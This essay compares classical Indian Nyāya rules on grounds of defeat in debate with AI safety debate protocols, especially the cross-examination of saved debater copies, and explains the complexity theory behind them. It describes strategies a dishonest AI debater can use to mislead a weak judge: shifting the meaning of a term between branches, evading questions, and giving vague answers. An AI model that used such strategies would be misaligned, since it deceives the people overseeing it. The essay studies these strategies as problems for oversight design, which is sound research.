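Nyāya is the school of Indian philosophy best known for its work on logic and debate. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, lists 22 grounds of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*). Asokan (2008), in *Philosophy of Charaka-samhita*, describes them in general as an inability to refute the opponent's thesis, or to re-establish one's own after the opponent has refuted it. Chatterjee, in *The Nyaya theory of Knowledge*, traces every ground to either misunderstanding or a lack of understanding. A debater therefore loses because the fault suggests that he does not properly understand the matter, though it does not prove that he is wrong.

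Six of the grounds for defeat concern a debater who fails to keep to his position. We can see how they differ by continuing an exchange from Vātsyāyana, an early commentator on the *Nyāya-sūtra*. *Futile and False Rejoinders, Sophistical Arguments and Early Indian Logic* (Prets, 2001) sets out the exchange in full. A proponent argues that the soul moves. His reason is that the soul is a substance with properties that cause motion, and his example is a lump of earth, which has such properties and moves. His opponent replies that the soul is everywhere, like the ether, and that the ether does not move.

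Many modern scholars have dismissed replies of this type as futile or sophistical. Prets thinks the opponent has a fair point. The two arguments have the same structure, and the proponent has not explained why a likeness to earth should count for more than a likeness to the ether. Neither side has committed a ground of defeat so far, but the proponent must now reply. The replies below are invented, and each would lose him the debate.

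| Ground of defeat | What the proponent might reply |
|---|---|
| Giving up the thesis (*pratijñāhāni*) | Perhaps a lump of earth does not move either |
| Shifting the thesis (*pratijñāntara*) | What moves is the soul of a living body |
| Contradicting the thesis (*pratijñāvirodha*) | The soul moves because it always stays where it is |
| Disowning the thesis (*pratijñāsaṃnyāsa*) | I never said that the soul moves |
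| Changing the reason (*hetvantara*) | The soul moves because it has those properties and is not everywhere |
| Departing from one's doctrine (*apasiddhānta*) | Each soul is confined to one body (from a member of a school that teaches that souls are everywhere) |

The proponent who gives up his thesis does so implicitly. His only example was the lump of earth, and he has conceded something about it that makes it useless as an example. The proponent who contradicts his thesis offers a reason that could not be true if the thesis were true, so the conflict is contained in one sentence. The proponent who disowns his thesis contradicts something he said a few minutes earlier, so the charge depends on people remembering it.

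A debater can shift his thesis or change his reason without contradicting himself. "The soul of a living body moves" is compatible with "the soul moves", and the longer reason in the table implies the shorter one the proponent gave at first, so a commitment store would show no conflict. The proponent still loses, because he changed his case after the objection. Neither Burley's rules nor Aristotle's definition would count this as defeat.

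They also penalize people who are honestly improving an argument. We normally want a debater who notices that he stated his reason too broadly to add the missing condition. Krabbe's rules allowed Peter to replace the almanac with the weather reports when Olga questioned it, but in a Nyāya contest she could have claimed the win.

Under the ground of departing from one's doctrine, a debater who argues as a member of a school has to respect what the school teaches, whether or not he has mentioned it in the debate. This resembles the unstated commitments that Krabbe lets a participant bring to light, but it is easier to enforce because an opponent can look up a school's teachings. An AI debater has no published doctrine on what "between" means. If it keeps one meaning within each branch but changes it from branch to branch, and only one branch takes place, it never has to shift its thesis or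 change its reason during the debate, so none of the six grounds applies.

### Evasion and silence

Many of the other grounds for defeat deal with debaters who avoid the argument. A debater can lose for changing the topic, talking nonsense, being incoherent or being impossible to understand. He can also lose for refusing to answer, not grasping his opponent's thesis or having no reply. Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03* describes two more grounds: breaking off the debate on some practical excuse for fear of losing, and ignoring an objection while raising the same one against a rival. The Nyāya writers treated the second as an implicit confession, since the objection still stands against the debater who failed to meet it.

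Debaters can trade accusations for some time. *Parley reason and rejoinder* (Prets 2003) discusses a passage in the *Nyāya-sūtra* that Vātsyāyana described as a six-step debate, in which both sides are blamed. The later commentator Vācaspati Miśra thought the passage was meant to show students what kind of arguing to avoid.

Under such rules, the dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments who ignored questions would have risked losing at once. The one who asked what "the density varying" meant might have avoided defeat, because a debater who needs a term explained can look the same as one who is stalling. Some of these grounds for defeat have little to do with truth. Shah comments that having no reply is hardly a logical point, and a debater can be right but unable to think of a reply.

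Four grounds concern how an argument is presented: putting its parts in the wrong order, leaving a part out, giving a second reason or example when one would do, and repeating oneself pointlessly. Another covers fallacious reasons, which anyone would count as faults. The remaining two concern the accusations.

### Missing a fault and calling a false one

Overlooking a fault in an opponent's argument is a ground of defeat, and so is finding fault with an opponent who has done nothing wrong.

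Advice in the *Carakasaṃhitā*, an early medical treatise, helps show why debaters needed protection from false charges. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, translates a passage on how a physician should handle a weak opponent in front of an ignorant audience that is friendly or neutral. The physician should speak in long, tangled sentences, mock his opponent and give him no chance to speak. He may also tell the opponent that he has abandoned his thesis. The passage does not require this charge to be true, and an ignorant audience would not know whether it was.

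Debaters would keep quiet whenever they were unsure if only false charges were penalized, and would object to everything if only missed faults were penalized. Under both rules, a debater has to judge how likely the fault is to be real. If that probability is p and either mistake loses him the debate, he loses with probability p by staying silent and 1 − p by objecting, so he should object when p is above one half. If a correct charge also wins him the debate, it makes sense to object at a somewhat lower probability.

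This calculation assumes that someone notices every mistake. False charges are likely to come to light because the accused debater has good reason to expose them. Missed faults are harder to catch. If a proponent changes his reason and his opponent doesn't notice, the proponent can't complain about the oversight without admitting the change. The audience would have to spot the fault without either debater mentioning it, which a weak judge in an AI debate usually can't do.

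In the argument about the soul, the proponent says that the soul moves because it has properties that cause motion, and the opponent objects that the soul is everywhere, like the ether. The proponent answers that he meant a substance that has those properties and is not everywhere. The opponent points out that the original reason did not include this restriction, so the proponent loses for changing his reason. The verdict does not settle whether the soul moves, or even whether the revised reason is good.

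Suppose instead that the opponent accuses the proponent of disowning his thesis, and the proponent correctly replies that he still says the soul moves. The opponent has made a false charge and missed the real fault, which was the proponent's change of reason. The opponent should lose for the false charge, but an alert audience could still object to the changed reason. The list of grounds for defeat does not by itself settle what to do when both debaters have committed one.

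### Debating for truth and debating to win

The *Nyāya-sūtra* distinguishes three kinds of debate, and its grounds of defeat do not apply equally to all of them. In *vāda*, a friendly debate, each side supports its thesis with a full five-part argument and criticises the other's by reasoning and accepted means of knowledge. *Jalpa*, or wrangling, also allows quibbles, counterbalancing replies like the one about the ether, and grounds of defeat. *Vitaṇḍā*, or cavilling, allows the same methods as *jalpa*, but the critic attacks the other side's thesis without defending one of his own.

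The difference is not absolute, since the definition of a friendly debate also requires speakers not to contradict their own doctrines. A speaker who did so would be at fault in any of the three kinds of debate. But in a friendly debate, someone who states a reason too broadly can presumably correct it and continue, because neither side gains by exposing the mistake. In a contest, the opponent can use that mistake to win.

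The *Nyāya-sūtra* defends contests of wrangling and cavilling as a way to protect the truth, as a fence of thorny branches protects sprouting seeds. The Nyāya writer Vātsyāyana added that people enter these contests because they want to win, but should do so to defend knowledge and not for profit or reputation.

Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, attacked this defence in the *Vādanyāya*. If debaters may use trickery to protect the truth, he asked, why not fingernails, weapons or fire? He thought that only giving a correct proof and exposing a false one protect the truth. He also held that educated people debate to help others, and that humiliating someone does not help them. Some later Nyāya writers seem to have accepted his point. Sasaki finds Dharmakīrti's idea of benefiting others in Bhāsarvajña, who wrote that a person with no desire to win should still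 enter a contest if provoked, for the sake of students who do not yet know the truth. Otherwise, he said, savage animals such as Buddhists would eat the sprout.

Dharmakīrti also cut the 22 grounds to two, one for each side. The proponent is at fault if he says something that does not contribute to his proof. The opponent is at fault if he fails to point out a defect in it, and this includes raising a defect that is not real. On this view, changing one's reason is not a separate offence. If the first reason did not prove the thesis, the proponent was already at fault when he gave it, and the opponent should say why it fails instead of complaining about the change.

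Shah reports that Jayanta, a Nyāya philosopher, replied that Dharmakīrti's two grounds, properly interpreted, just repeat the two parts of the *Nyāya-sūtra*'s own definition, misunderstanding and lack of understanding. Jayanta held that the 22 grounds were only examples. If so, the two sides were closer than they seemed, but a list of examples still affects how people debate, because they learn from it what to accuse each other of.

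Dharmakīrti's larger change was to separate committing a fault from losing. In his system the proponent wins by explaining the truth, and the opponent wins by removing a misunderstanding through showing a real fault in the proof. Sasaki works through a case in which the proponent gives a correct proof, the opponent objects to a fault that is not there, and the proponent fails to answer. Neither wins, because the opponent has shown no real fault and the proponent has left the opponent's mistake uncorrected. The other results in the table follow from the same definitions.

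| What happens in the debate | Under the Nyāya grounds | Under Dharmakīrti's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is bad, and the opponent shows why | The proponent loses | The opponent wins |
| The proof is bad, and the opponent misses the fault | Both have committed a ground of defeat | Nobody wins |
| The proof is good, and the proponent answers a false charge | The opponent loses | The proponent wins |
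| The proof is good, and the proponent lets a false charge pass | Both have committed a ground of defeat | Nobody wins |

His rules tie victory much more closely to the truth. They also make judging harder, because the judge has to know whether the proof was sound and whether the alleged fault was real. An audience that knows nothing about souls can still tell that a speaker has changed his reason by comparing what he said before and after the objection. When the judge is weaker than the debaters, the faults that are easiest to check are often the least informative about who is right.

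## Cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater

Developers can check what an AI debater meant by a statement by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and questioning the copy later. Aristotle's answerer had no such way to prove that a distinction he drew late had been in his mind all along. Barnes and colleagues added this check to their debate rules in 2019 and called it cross-examination.

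Barnes told Filan (2021) that the idea came from wanting debaters to commit in advance to every claim they would need. She first thought of making them list those claims at the start, but this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions and an opponent would look for a question the list did not cover. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Voss suggested asking questions of a version of the debater that does not know what came later in the debate. The debater must then be ready to answer any question, but only has to write down the answers that someone asks for.

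### How the questioning works

A debater can cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument of its own. The procedure has six steps:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The statement can be a claim, an objection or an earlier answer under cross-examination.
2. The debate continues into one branch.
3. The opponent picks the statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
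4. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It knows the debate up to its own statement and nothing after that, so it does not know which branch followed.
5. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times, and chooses which answer to show the judge. The copies that answer cannot communicate with one another.
6. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript, with a note of which debater gave the answer.

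The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the opponent quotes. Saving a copy is easy when the debater is a language model, because the copy is the same model given the transcript only up to the statement being questioned.

Barnes explained to Filan that this amounts to defining a debater's statement to mean whatever the debater would have said if asked to clarify it right after writing it. Under this definition, a debater is committed to its sentences, as with a commitment store, and also to that clarification, which the opponent can obtain.

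Barnes and colleagues mention two further benefits. A debater can make its opponent take a position on a question at any point, and the two debaters can build a pool of claims that both accept.

### Why neither kind of answer helps a dishonest debater

In the general form of the trick, claim X is true only when read as X1 and supports conclusion Y only when read as X2. The live debater picks whichever reading protects the part of the argument under attack, but the saved copy can't tell which part that is, so it has to settle on one reading or vary its answers.

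The honest debater attacks the step from X to Y if the copy consistently answers X1, and attacks X itself if the copy consistently answers X2. In the primes example, if the copy says "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the range contains only one prime instead of two. A consistent debater is in much the same position as the program in the pixel game that had to name its false digit at the start.

A debater can still be caught if its copy varies its answers. The honest debater finds out which reading the copy gives more often, and attacks the part of the argument that this reading makes false. The live debater will want to switch to the other reading, but the honest debater can then quote the copy to show the judge that the debater gave one meaning when it made the statement and another when it had to defend it. With two possible answers, the more common one comes up at least half the time, so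 if the copies answer independently, the chance of never getting it in ten tries is at most 1 in 1,024.

Explaining the change of meaning to the judge had not worked reliably. If the honest debater can quote a saved copy instead, the judge only has to compare two short statements about what one phrase means.

The dilemma also depends on the honest debater being able to steer the debate to the false part. The 2019 rules let debaters object either to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together, so the honest debater could attack both X and the step from X to Y. But the dishonest debater chose which of the disputed objections to pursue, and could choose one of its own. Barnes and Christiano later changed the rules so that debaters give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If both are willing to do so, the system picks one of them at random. An honest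 debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and win them back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to search a correct argument for mistakes will find none and lose those points.

In a long debate, the honest debater may have to choose a branch well before it knows which of its opponent's answers it will need, so it helps to be able to predict them. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would be two copies of one model and would share activations, the values the model computes internally. The honest debater should then know what its opponent plans to answer. The argument is weaker if the debaters are different models, or if one cannot predict the other.

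### The iceberg example

The iceberg debate is an example with a concept that is harder to define than "between". The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower as it loses air, which increases its displacement and spills the water.

To illustrate the mistake, suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms and has a 10-litre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 90 litres of the iceberg are below the waterline, made up of 80 litres of ice and 10 of air. (The air's weight is negligible.) When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice still weighs 90 kilograms, so it sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline.

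| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 80 litres | 90 litres |
| Air | 10 litres | None |
| Ice and air together | 90 litres | 90 litres |

The water level depends on the quantity in the last row, which stays the same, so nothing spills. The dishonest debater uses the first row to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the last row to defend the claim that an increase causes a spill.

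The honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three cases.

In the first case, the copy usually answers that it means only the ice. The ice's displacement does increase, so the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater has claimed an increase only for the ice. In the invented figures, the extra 10 litres of ice replace 10 litres of air. If the dishonest debater then says that it meant the total, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer.

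In the second case, the copy usually answers that it means the ice and the air. On this reading, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because "the iceberg" now includes the air, which escapes instead of sinking. If the dishonest debater replies that it was talking about the ice, the honest debater can again quote the copy's answer to contradict it.

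In the third case, the copy refuses to answer or says that neither option is right. The honest debater rewords the question to deal with the copy's complaint. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater can quote the copy to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

The third case, a refusal, is the least satisfactory because it does not make a particular part of the argument false, as the copy's answers do in the first two. The judge has to decide whether the question was fair. As with the question about varying density, the judge may be unable to tell whether the copy is stalling or honestly puzzled.

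Barnes and colleagues reply that a dishonest debater must at some point make specific claims to argue for anything. Suppose the honest debater asks whether C is true, and the dishonest debater's copy answers that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. The dishonest debater should then be unable to use C in its argument, because the honest debater can quote that answer. Vague answers would therefore limit the premises the dishonest debater can use. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

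The third case also shows how much the example depends on the question. The honest debater asked about two specific readings of one phrase, so a single answer was enough to choose between them. Barnes and colleagues hoped cross-examination would also work on concepts that no single answer could fully specify. They argued that a debater who may be asked about any detail has in effect committed to all the details at the start, but they described this argument as "hand-wavy".

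### What the judge should assume

After the honest debater quotes the copy, the judge must still decide how much a contradiction matters. Barnes and colleagues told judges that both debaters were trying to convince them, but that exactly one was trying to be as helpful as possible and making true claims. A judge who finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled can therefore decide against that debater. The judge can also accept any claim both debaters agree on, because the honest one would not have agreed to something false.

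This is a kind of self-contradiction rule, although the judge has to apply it and the debate doesn't end automatically. It also makes judging easier, because weighing the whole case for one answer against the whole case for another can be much harder than deciding whether a debater has lied.

The assumption will often be false, because both debaters may lie, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty can be the best strategy even so. Suppose that an honest debater beats any dishonest one 60% of the time, and that two honest debaters each win half the time. The possible results are then as follows:

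| | Opponent is honest | Opponent is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A debater who is honest wins | 50% | 60% |
| A debater who is dishonest wins | 40% | Depends on the judge |

When both debaters lie, the judge may decide poorly, because the instruction does not fit that case. But one of the debaters wins at most half the time, and could raise this to 60% by becoming honest. Two honest debaters have no such reason to change, because either would fall to 40% by starting to lie. This holds whatever the judge does when both lie, and for any figure above 50% in place of 60%.

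The argument assumes that honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Good debate rules have to make this true, so the argument cannot be evidence that they do. It also applies only to debaters who are free to be honest, which excludes a debater ordered to defend the wrong answer.

Even if the argument is right about the best strategy, training may not find it. If the judge prefers a completely honest debater to a dishonest one, but does not reliably prefer a slightly dishonest debater to a very dishonest one, two dishonest debaters learn little from winning or losing. Barnes and colleagues raised this problem but had not worked out how serious it would be.

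### Tests with people

Barnes and her colleagues tested their rules by playing the debaters themselves or paying contractors to do so. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this. They would run some debates, look for a dishonest strategy that worked, and change the rules to stop it. If a set of rules withstood this, they planned to try harder questions, more debates, outside attackers and a bounty for anyone who could break it.

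Their first, more conventional plan was to show transcripts to many paid online workers and measure how accurately they judged the answers. The baselines would be the workers' accuracy before they read anything and their accuracy after they read a single explanation, which might support the right answer or a wrong one. They dropped this plan partly because it was slow. They also wanted honesty's advantage to be obvious without statistics, which is why they set the target of more than 90% correct judgements within ten minutes.

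The questions from *Thinking Physics* suited this purpose because the debaters could be sure of the answers while careful judges often got them wrong. The team also wanted questions that had no quick, decisive argument for the right answer and that required understanding instead of observation. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happened but nobody could explain why. Other questions turned out to be underspecified. While inventing a dishonest argument, the team would notice a reasonable case for another answer.

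Cross-examination can't repair a question of that sort, because no debater wrote it. Barnes and Christiano later added a person to rule on what the original question meant. This person saw only the debaters' queries about the wording and did not know the answer. They also began screening judges, who had to get all five questions on a critical-reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The second requirement was meant to ensure that the physics would still be hard for them.

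Human debaters posed a more basic problem, since nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team used what they called good-faith backtracking instead. Suppose the honest debater argued for two rounds on the assumption that "displacement" meant the total, but the opponent now says it meant only the ice. The debaters return to the round where the term appeared, and the opponent confirms that meaning. They then replay the debate from there, and the honest debater can make different moves.

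If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues consider this equivalent to making the debaters commit to those answers. The backtracking procedure requires good faith, because a debater about to lose could keep giving surprising answers and the debate would never finish. Barnes and colleagues also proposed a version for teams of two, which they had not tested.

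Backtracking leaves out an important part of the proposal, because a person who answers a question about an earlier round has seen everything since. Only good faith prevents them from choosing the convenient answer and sticking to it. They also answer only once, so the opponent cannot collect ten independent answers. Debates of this kind can show whether an honest debater wins after the opponent has committed to a reading, but not whether questioning a copy would make a determined liar commit.

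Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed ambiguity among their previous problems, with cross-examination as the solution. Barnes told Filan the following year that they thought they had fixed the problem by changing the rules. The worked examples and the dilemma give some support for this view, but the published results don't show how often judges reached the right answer with or without cross-examination.

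### Later versions of the rule

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of debate in which a model, Alice, learns to win against a copy of itself, Bob. Bob can question Alice as she was at an earlier move, and the judge sees her answers. Hubinger suggests that cross-examination might help if some positions are easier to defend than others regardless of whether they are true.

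He mainly adds transparency tools, which let debaters inspect each other's internal workings. A debater could also use these on an earlier version of its opponent, and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. This might expose a dishonest debater that gives the same false answer every time and so never contradicts itself.

But Hubinger sees difficulties in training debaters to do this. In his version, the second debater has to defend the second most probable answer, so it must argue for things it does not believe. Any ban on deception would have to make an exception for this. The debaters would also need examples of catching a deceptive model, and producing those examples seems to require training deceptive models.

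*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, includes cross-examination and calls local adaptation "path-dependent lying". At any point, a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current context and ask it whether a proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent is penalized if it contradicts that answer.

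| Version | What the questioned debater remembers | What its opponent can ask | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | The debate up to its own statement | Any short question about that statement | The answers that the opponent quotes |
| Hubinger | The debate up to an earlier move | Questions to the earlier version | The answers |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Nothing of the current context | Whether a proposition is true or false | The answer, as part of the main debate |

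A true-or-false question makes contradictions easier to recognise, because the judge does not have to decide whether two differently worded explanations conflict. It also makes the evasions in the third iceberg case harder, because the debater cannot answer with a question of its own.

The drawback is that the question has to be clear on its own. A copy that remembers writing "the iceberg's displacement" can explain what it meant. If a debater remembers nothing of the debate, its opponent has to ask a question that makes sense without that context, such as whether the total volume of ice and air below the waterline increases when the air escapes. If the dishonest debater says yes, it has committed to a falsehood that the honest debater can attack. If it says no, it can't use an increase in that volume to explain why the water spills. But to ask this question, the honest debater must already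 be able to state the relevant reading in a sentence, which was the original difficulty with complicated concepts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that the penalty makes path-dependent lying a worse strategy than honesty. It also states that cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems. Both claims are theoretical, and the paper later lists path-dependent lying among the issues that still need theoretical work.

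It is less clear whether anyone has trained debaters under the rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* surveys debate experiments, including several that trained language models to debate. In one, by Arnesen and colleagues in 2024, training on a reading-comprehension task raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. In another, debates about code in front of judges who could not program gave mostly negative results. The survey does not describe any experiment, with or without training, as using cross-examination, but it dates from April 2025 and does not cover later work.

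Erasing a language model's memory of a debate is simple, so technical difficulty probably does not explain the gap. Training models to debate is much harder, because they have to learn over several turns in a game with very many possible strategies. Many experiments have therefore used simpler debates, and two of the human studies in the survey had only one or two turns. When a debate has no recursion and the judge reads all of it, a debater has no unseen branches to adapt to, so cross-examination is much less useful.

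## What non-communicating copies add in theory

In theory, a weak judge can settle much harder problems if debaters can question copies of each other. Complexity theorists replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, assume both debaters play as well as possible, and ask on which problems the honest debater is sure to win. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the answer is the class PSPACE for plain debate and the class NEXP for debate with cross-examination.

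### From PSPACE to NEXP

A complexity class groups problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with the length of the question. For a question n characters long, a polynomial amount is a fixed power of n, such as n³, and an exponential amount is something like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The judge always works in polynomial time, so it needs more help with the harder classes.

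| Class | What it contains | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? | No help |
| NP | Problems with solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time | Can we colour this map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match? | A system that proposes a solution |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, if both sides play perfectly? | A debate |
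| NEXP | Problems with solutions that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | Can we colour a map of 2ⁿ countries in the same way, given a short program that lists who borders whom? | A debate with cross-examination |

Irving and colleagues proved the result for plain debate. When Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win if some x convinces the judge whatever y Bob chooses. Logicians write this as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further statement adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"), and formulas with polynomially many of these can express every problem in PSPACE.

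Plain debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who should win by trying every possible transcript in turn. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store one transcript at a time. When it moves to a new branch, it can erase what Alice said in the last one.

Local adaptation works for the same reason. Alice's best answer in one branch need not agree with her best answer in another, so a debater can count the number 5 in both halves of a range. If her answers had to agree across branches, the computer could no longer discard them. It would have to store an answer to every question that might come up, and there can be exponentially many.

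The map of 2ⁿ countries shows how copies make Alice's answers consistent. Alice claims that three colours are enough. The full colouring is far too long to read, so Bob can only ask about a few countries. If Alice hears all his questions, she can often choose each colour to fit the ones she has already given. Suppose instead that Bob asks one copy of Alice about a country and another copy about its neighbour, and neither copy knows the other's question. The copies can only be sure their answers are consistent if they all follow one colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, the one they follow must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair.

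*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which sorts proposals for aligning AI by complexity class, also puts debate in PSPACE and debate with cross-examination in NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that the proofs behind such a list only set a minimum, so a proposal could turn out to be stronger. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though most complexity theorists expect it to be. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

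### A computation too big to describe

Barnes and colleagues explain the benefit of copies using a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that changes its memory one small step at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its memory is too large to fit in the debate transcript. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about the machine's final state, the full contents of its memory at the end.

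If the states were short, the debaters could keep halving the computation, as they halved the range when counting primes. In each round, the dishonest debater would give the state at the halfway point, so a debate about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take only 100 rounds.

With such a large memory, the dishonest debater can only give a short description of the halfway state, and many different states fit any such description. This ambiguity causes no problem in the first round. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one halfway state follows from the start and exactly one leads to the claimed end. The two states must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks about a bit where they differ. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the mistake is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half.

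After another round or so, the debate concerns a stretch of the computation from X through Y to Z, and the transcript contains only short descriptions of all three. Exponentially many readings of Y may follow from some reading of X, and exponentially many may lead to some reading of Z, even if no reading does both. Each question settles only one bit, so the honest debater can't narrow down the readings enough with a polynomial number of questions. The dishonest debater waits to see which half of the stretch the honest debater attacks, then chooses a reading that protects that half. The same trick was used with the four readings of "between".

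Now suppose the honest debater can question copies from the start of the game. Barnes and colleagues first consider a dishonest debater that has a particular value in mind for every bit of every state, and whose copies give that value more than half the time. Nobody has written these values down, but together they form a complete record of the computation. The record starts correctly and ends in a false state, so at least one step in it must be wrong. The honest debater can find that step as if the record were on paper:

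1. The honest debater works out which half of the record contains a wrong step, and takes the debate into that half.
2. The debaters repeat this until they disagree about a single step.
3. One step of a Turing machine depends on only a few bits, so the dishonest debater has to state those bits and the judge can read them.
4. If the stated bits match the record, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules.
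5. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks early copies about that bit. They do not know that the debate has ended up at this step, and more than half of them give the value in the record.

The honest debater needs only one copy to contradict the changed bit. If each copy does so with probability p, independently of the others, then none of m copies does so with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability of at least one contradiction is therefore

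1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

The earlier case of ten questions with p = 0.5 gives 1,023/1,024, or just over 99.9%. The number of questions needed rises quickly as p falls:

| Chance that each copy contradicts the claim | Chance of a contradiction in 10 questions | Questions needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 66 |
| 1% | 10% | 688 |

The cases in the last two rows don't arise in the Turing-machine argument, because a bit has only two values and the record contains the one that copies give more often. They could arise in English, where a copy can choose among many answers and may only occasionally give one that conflicts with the later claim.

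A debater might try to avoid having a record by answering at random. If its copies say 0 half the time and 1 half the time, ten of them will all agree only about once in 500 attempts. In the other attempts, the honest debater can quote two copies that gave opposite answers to the same question. Disagreement becomes more likely as the number of possible answers grows, and with 20 equally likely answers, two copies disagree 95% of the time. The debater can reduce these disagreements only by favouring one answer, which gives it a record again.

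### Multi-prover proofs and forgetful players

Complexity theorists studied separate questioning long before AI debate. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a judge questions two provers who can't communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time judge can use these proofs to check any problem in NEXP, whereas with a single prover it can check only problems in PSPACE. Separating the provers helps for much the same reason that police question suspects in separate rooms. The provers can agree on a story beforehand, but can't adjust it to each other's answers.

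In a multi-prover proof, both provers may want to deceive the judge, so the judge has to find the lie without help. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this by rewriting the problem as statements about polynomials. If a claim about one of these polynomials is false, it is false at almost every point, so a randomly chosen question is likely to expose it.

This method requires questions that make no sense to a person. A reviewer can say whether a paragraph is misleading, but not what the verdict would be if some of the bits encoding it were 7 instead of 0 or 1. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box, such as human judgement. It shows that judges can still check such computations efficiently if the provers compete. In a debate, the judge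 doesn't need polynomials to find a lie, because the opponent can point it out and has an incentive to do so.

Game theorists can also describe cross-examination in terms of imperfect recall, which means that a player must sometimes move without remembering what happened earlier. For example, they can treat two bridge partners as one player who looks at one hand, forgets it, and then looks at the other. A debater and its saved copies also act like one player with imperfect recall, which may lose a game that it would have won if it had remembered everything.

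### Debates that an honest system can afford

In the NEXP argument, the debaters can find a mistake in an exponentially long computation, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted protocols that an honest debater could carry out. They give the example of training a model to draft contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having an expert read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive, so they want to show the expert a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

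They treat the work as a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes", and Bob disputes this. They describe a protocol by how long the honest debater needs, how long the judge needs, and how many questions the judge puts to people. If the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice must win with probability at least c, where c is above one half, whatever Bob does. If it is "no", an honest Bob must keep Alice's chance of winning to at most s, where s is below one half. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power.

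Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate with cross-examination by adding two rules. Alice, Bob and the judge can all question independent copies of both debaters, and these copies can't communicate with one another. The judge can also read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

In their theorems, O(...) means an amount that grows no faster than the expression in brackets, ignoring constant factors, so O(1) is a fixed number. S is the memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors.

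| Theorem | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people | What the copies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | There are none |
| 5.3, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Nothing |
| 6.2, with cross-examination and variable human judgements | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | Supply random numbers |

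The protocol for Theorem 5.1 uses the familiar halving, and the judge must read every halfway state that Alice writes out, each of size S. This is still better than the best known method with a single prover, in which the judge's time grows with S² and which fails if the computation uses human judgement.

In the protocol for Theorem 5.3, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only the bits needed to check that step. Suppose the computation takes about a billion steps (2³⁰), uses a million bits of memory, and includes questions to people that are up to a thousand bits long. Ignoring constant factors, the judge needs about 30 million units of time under Theorem 5.1 but only about 30,000 under Theorem 5.3.

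This protocol counts as cross-examination under the definition, even though nobody questions a copy. The whole gain comes from letting the judge skip most of the transcript. Alice has already written down all her answers, so she can't adapt them to Bob's choice. In the Turing-machine argument, the record is exponentially long and nobody could write it, so the debaters need copies in its place.

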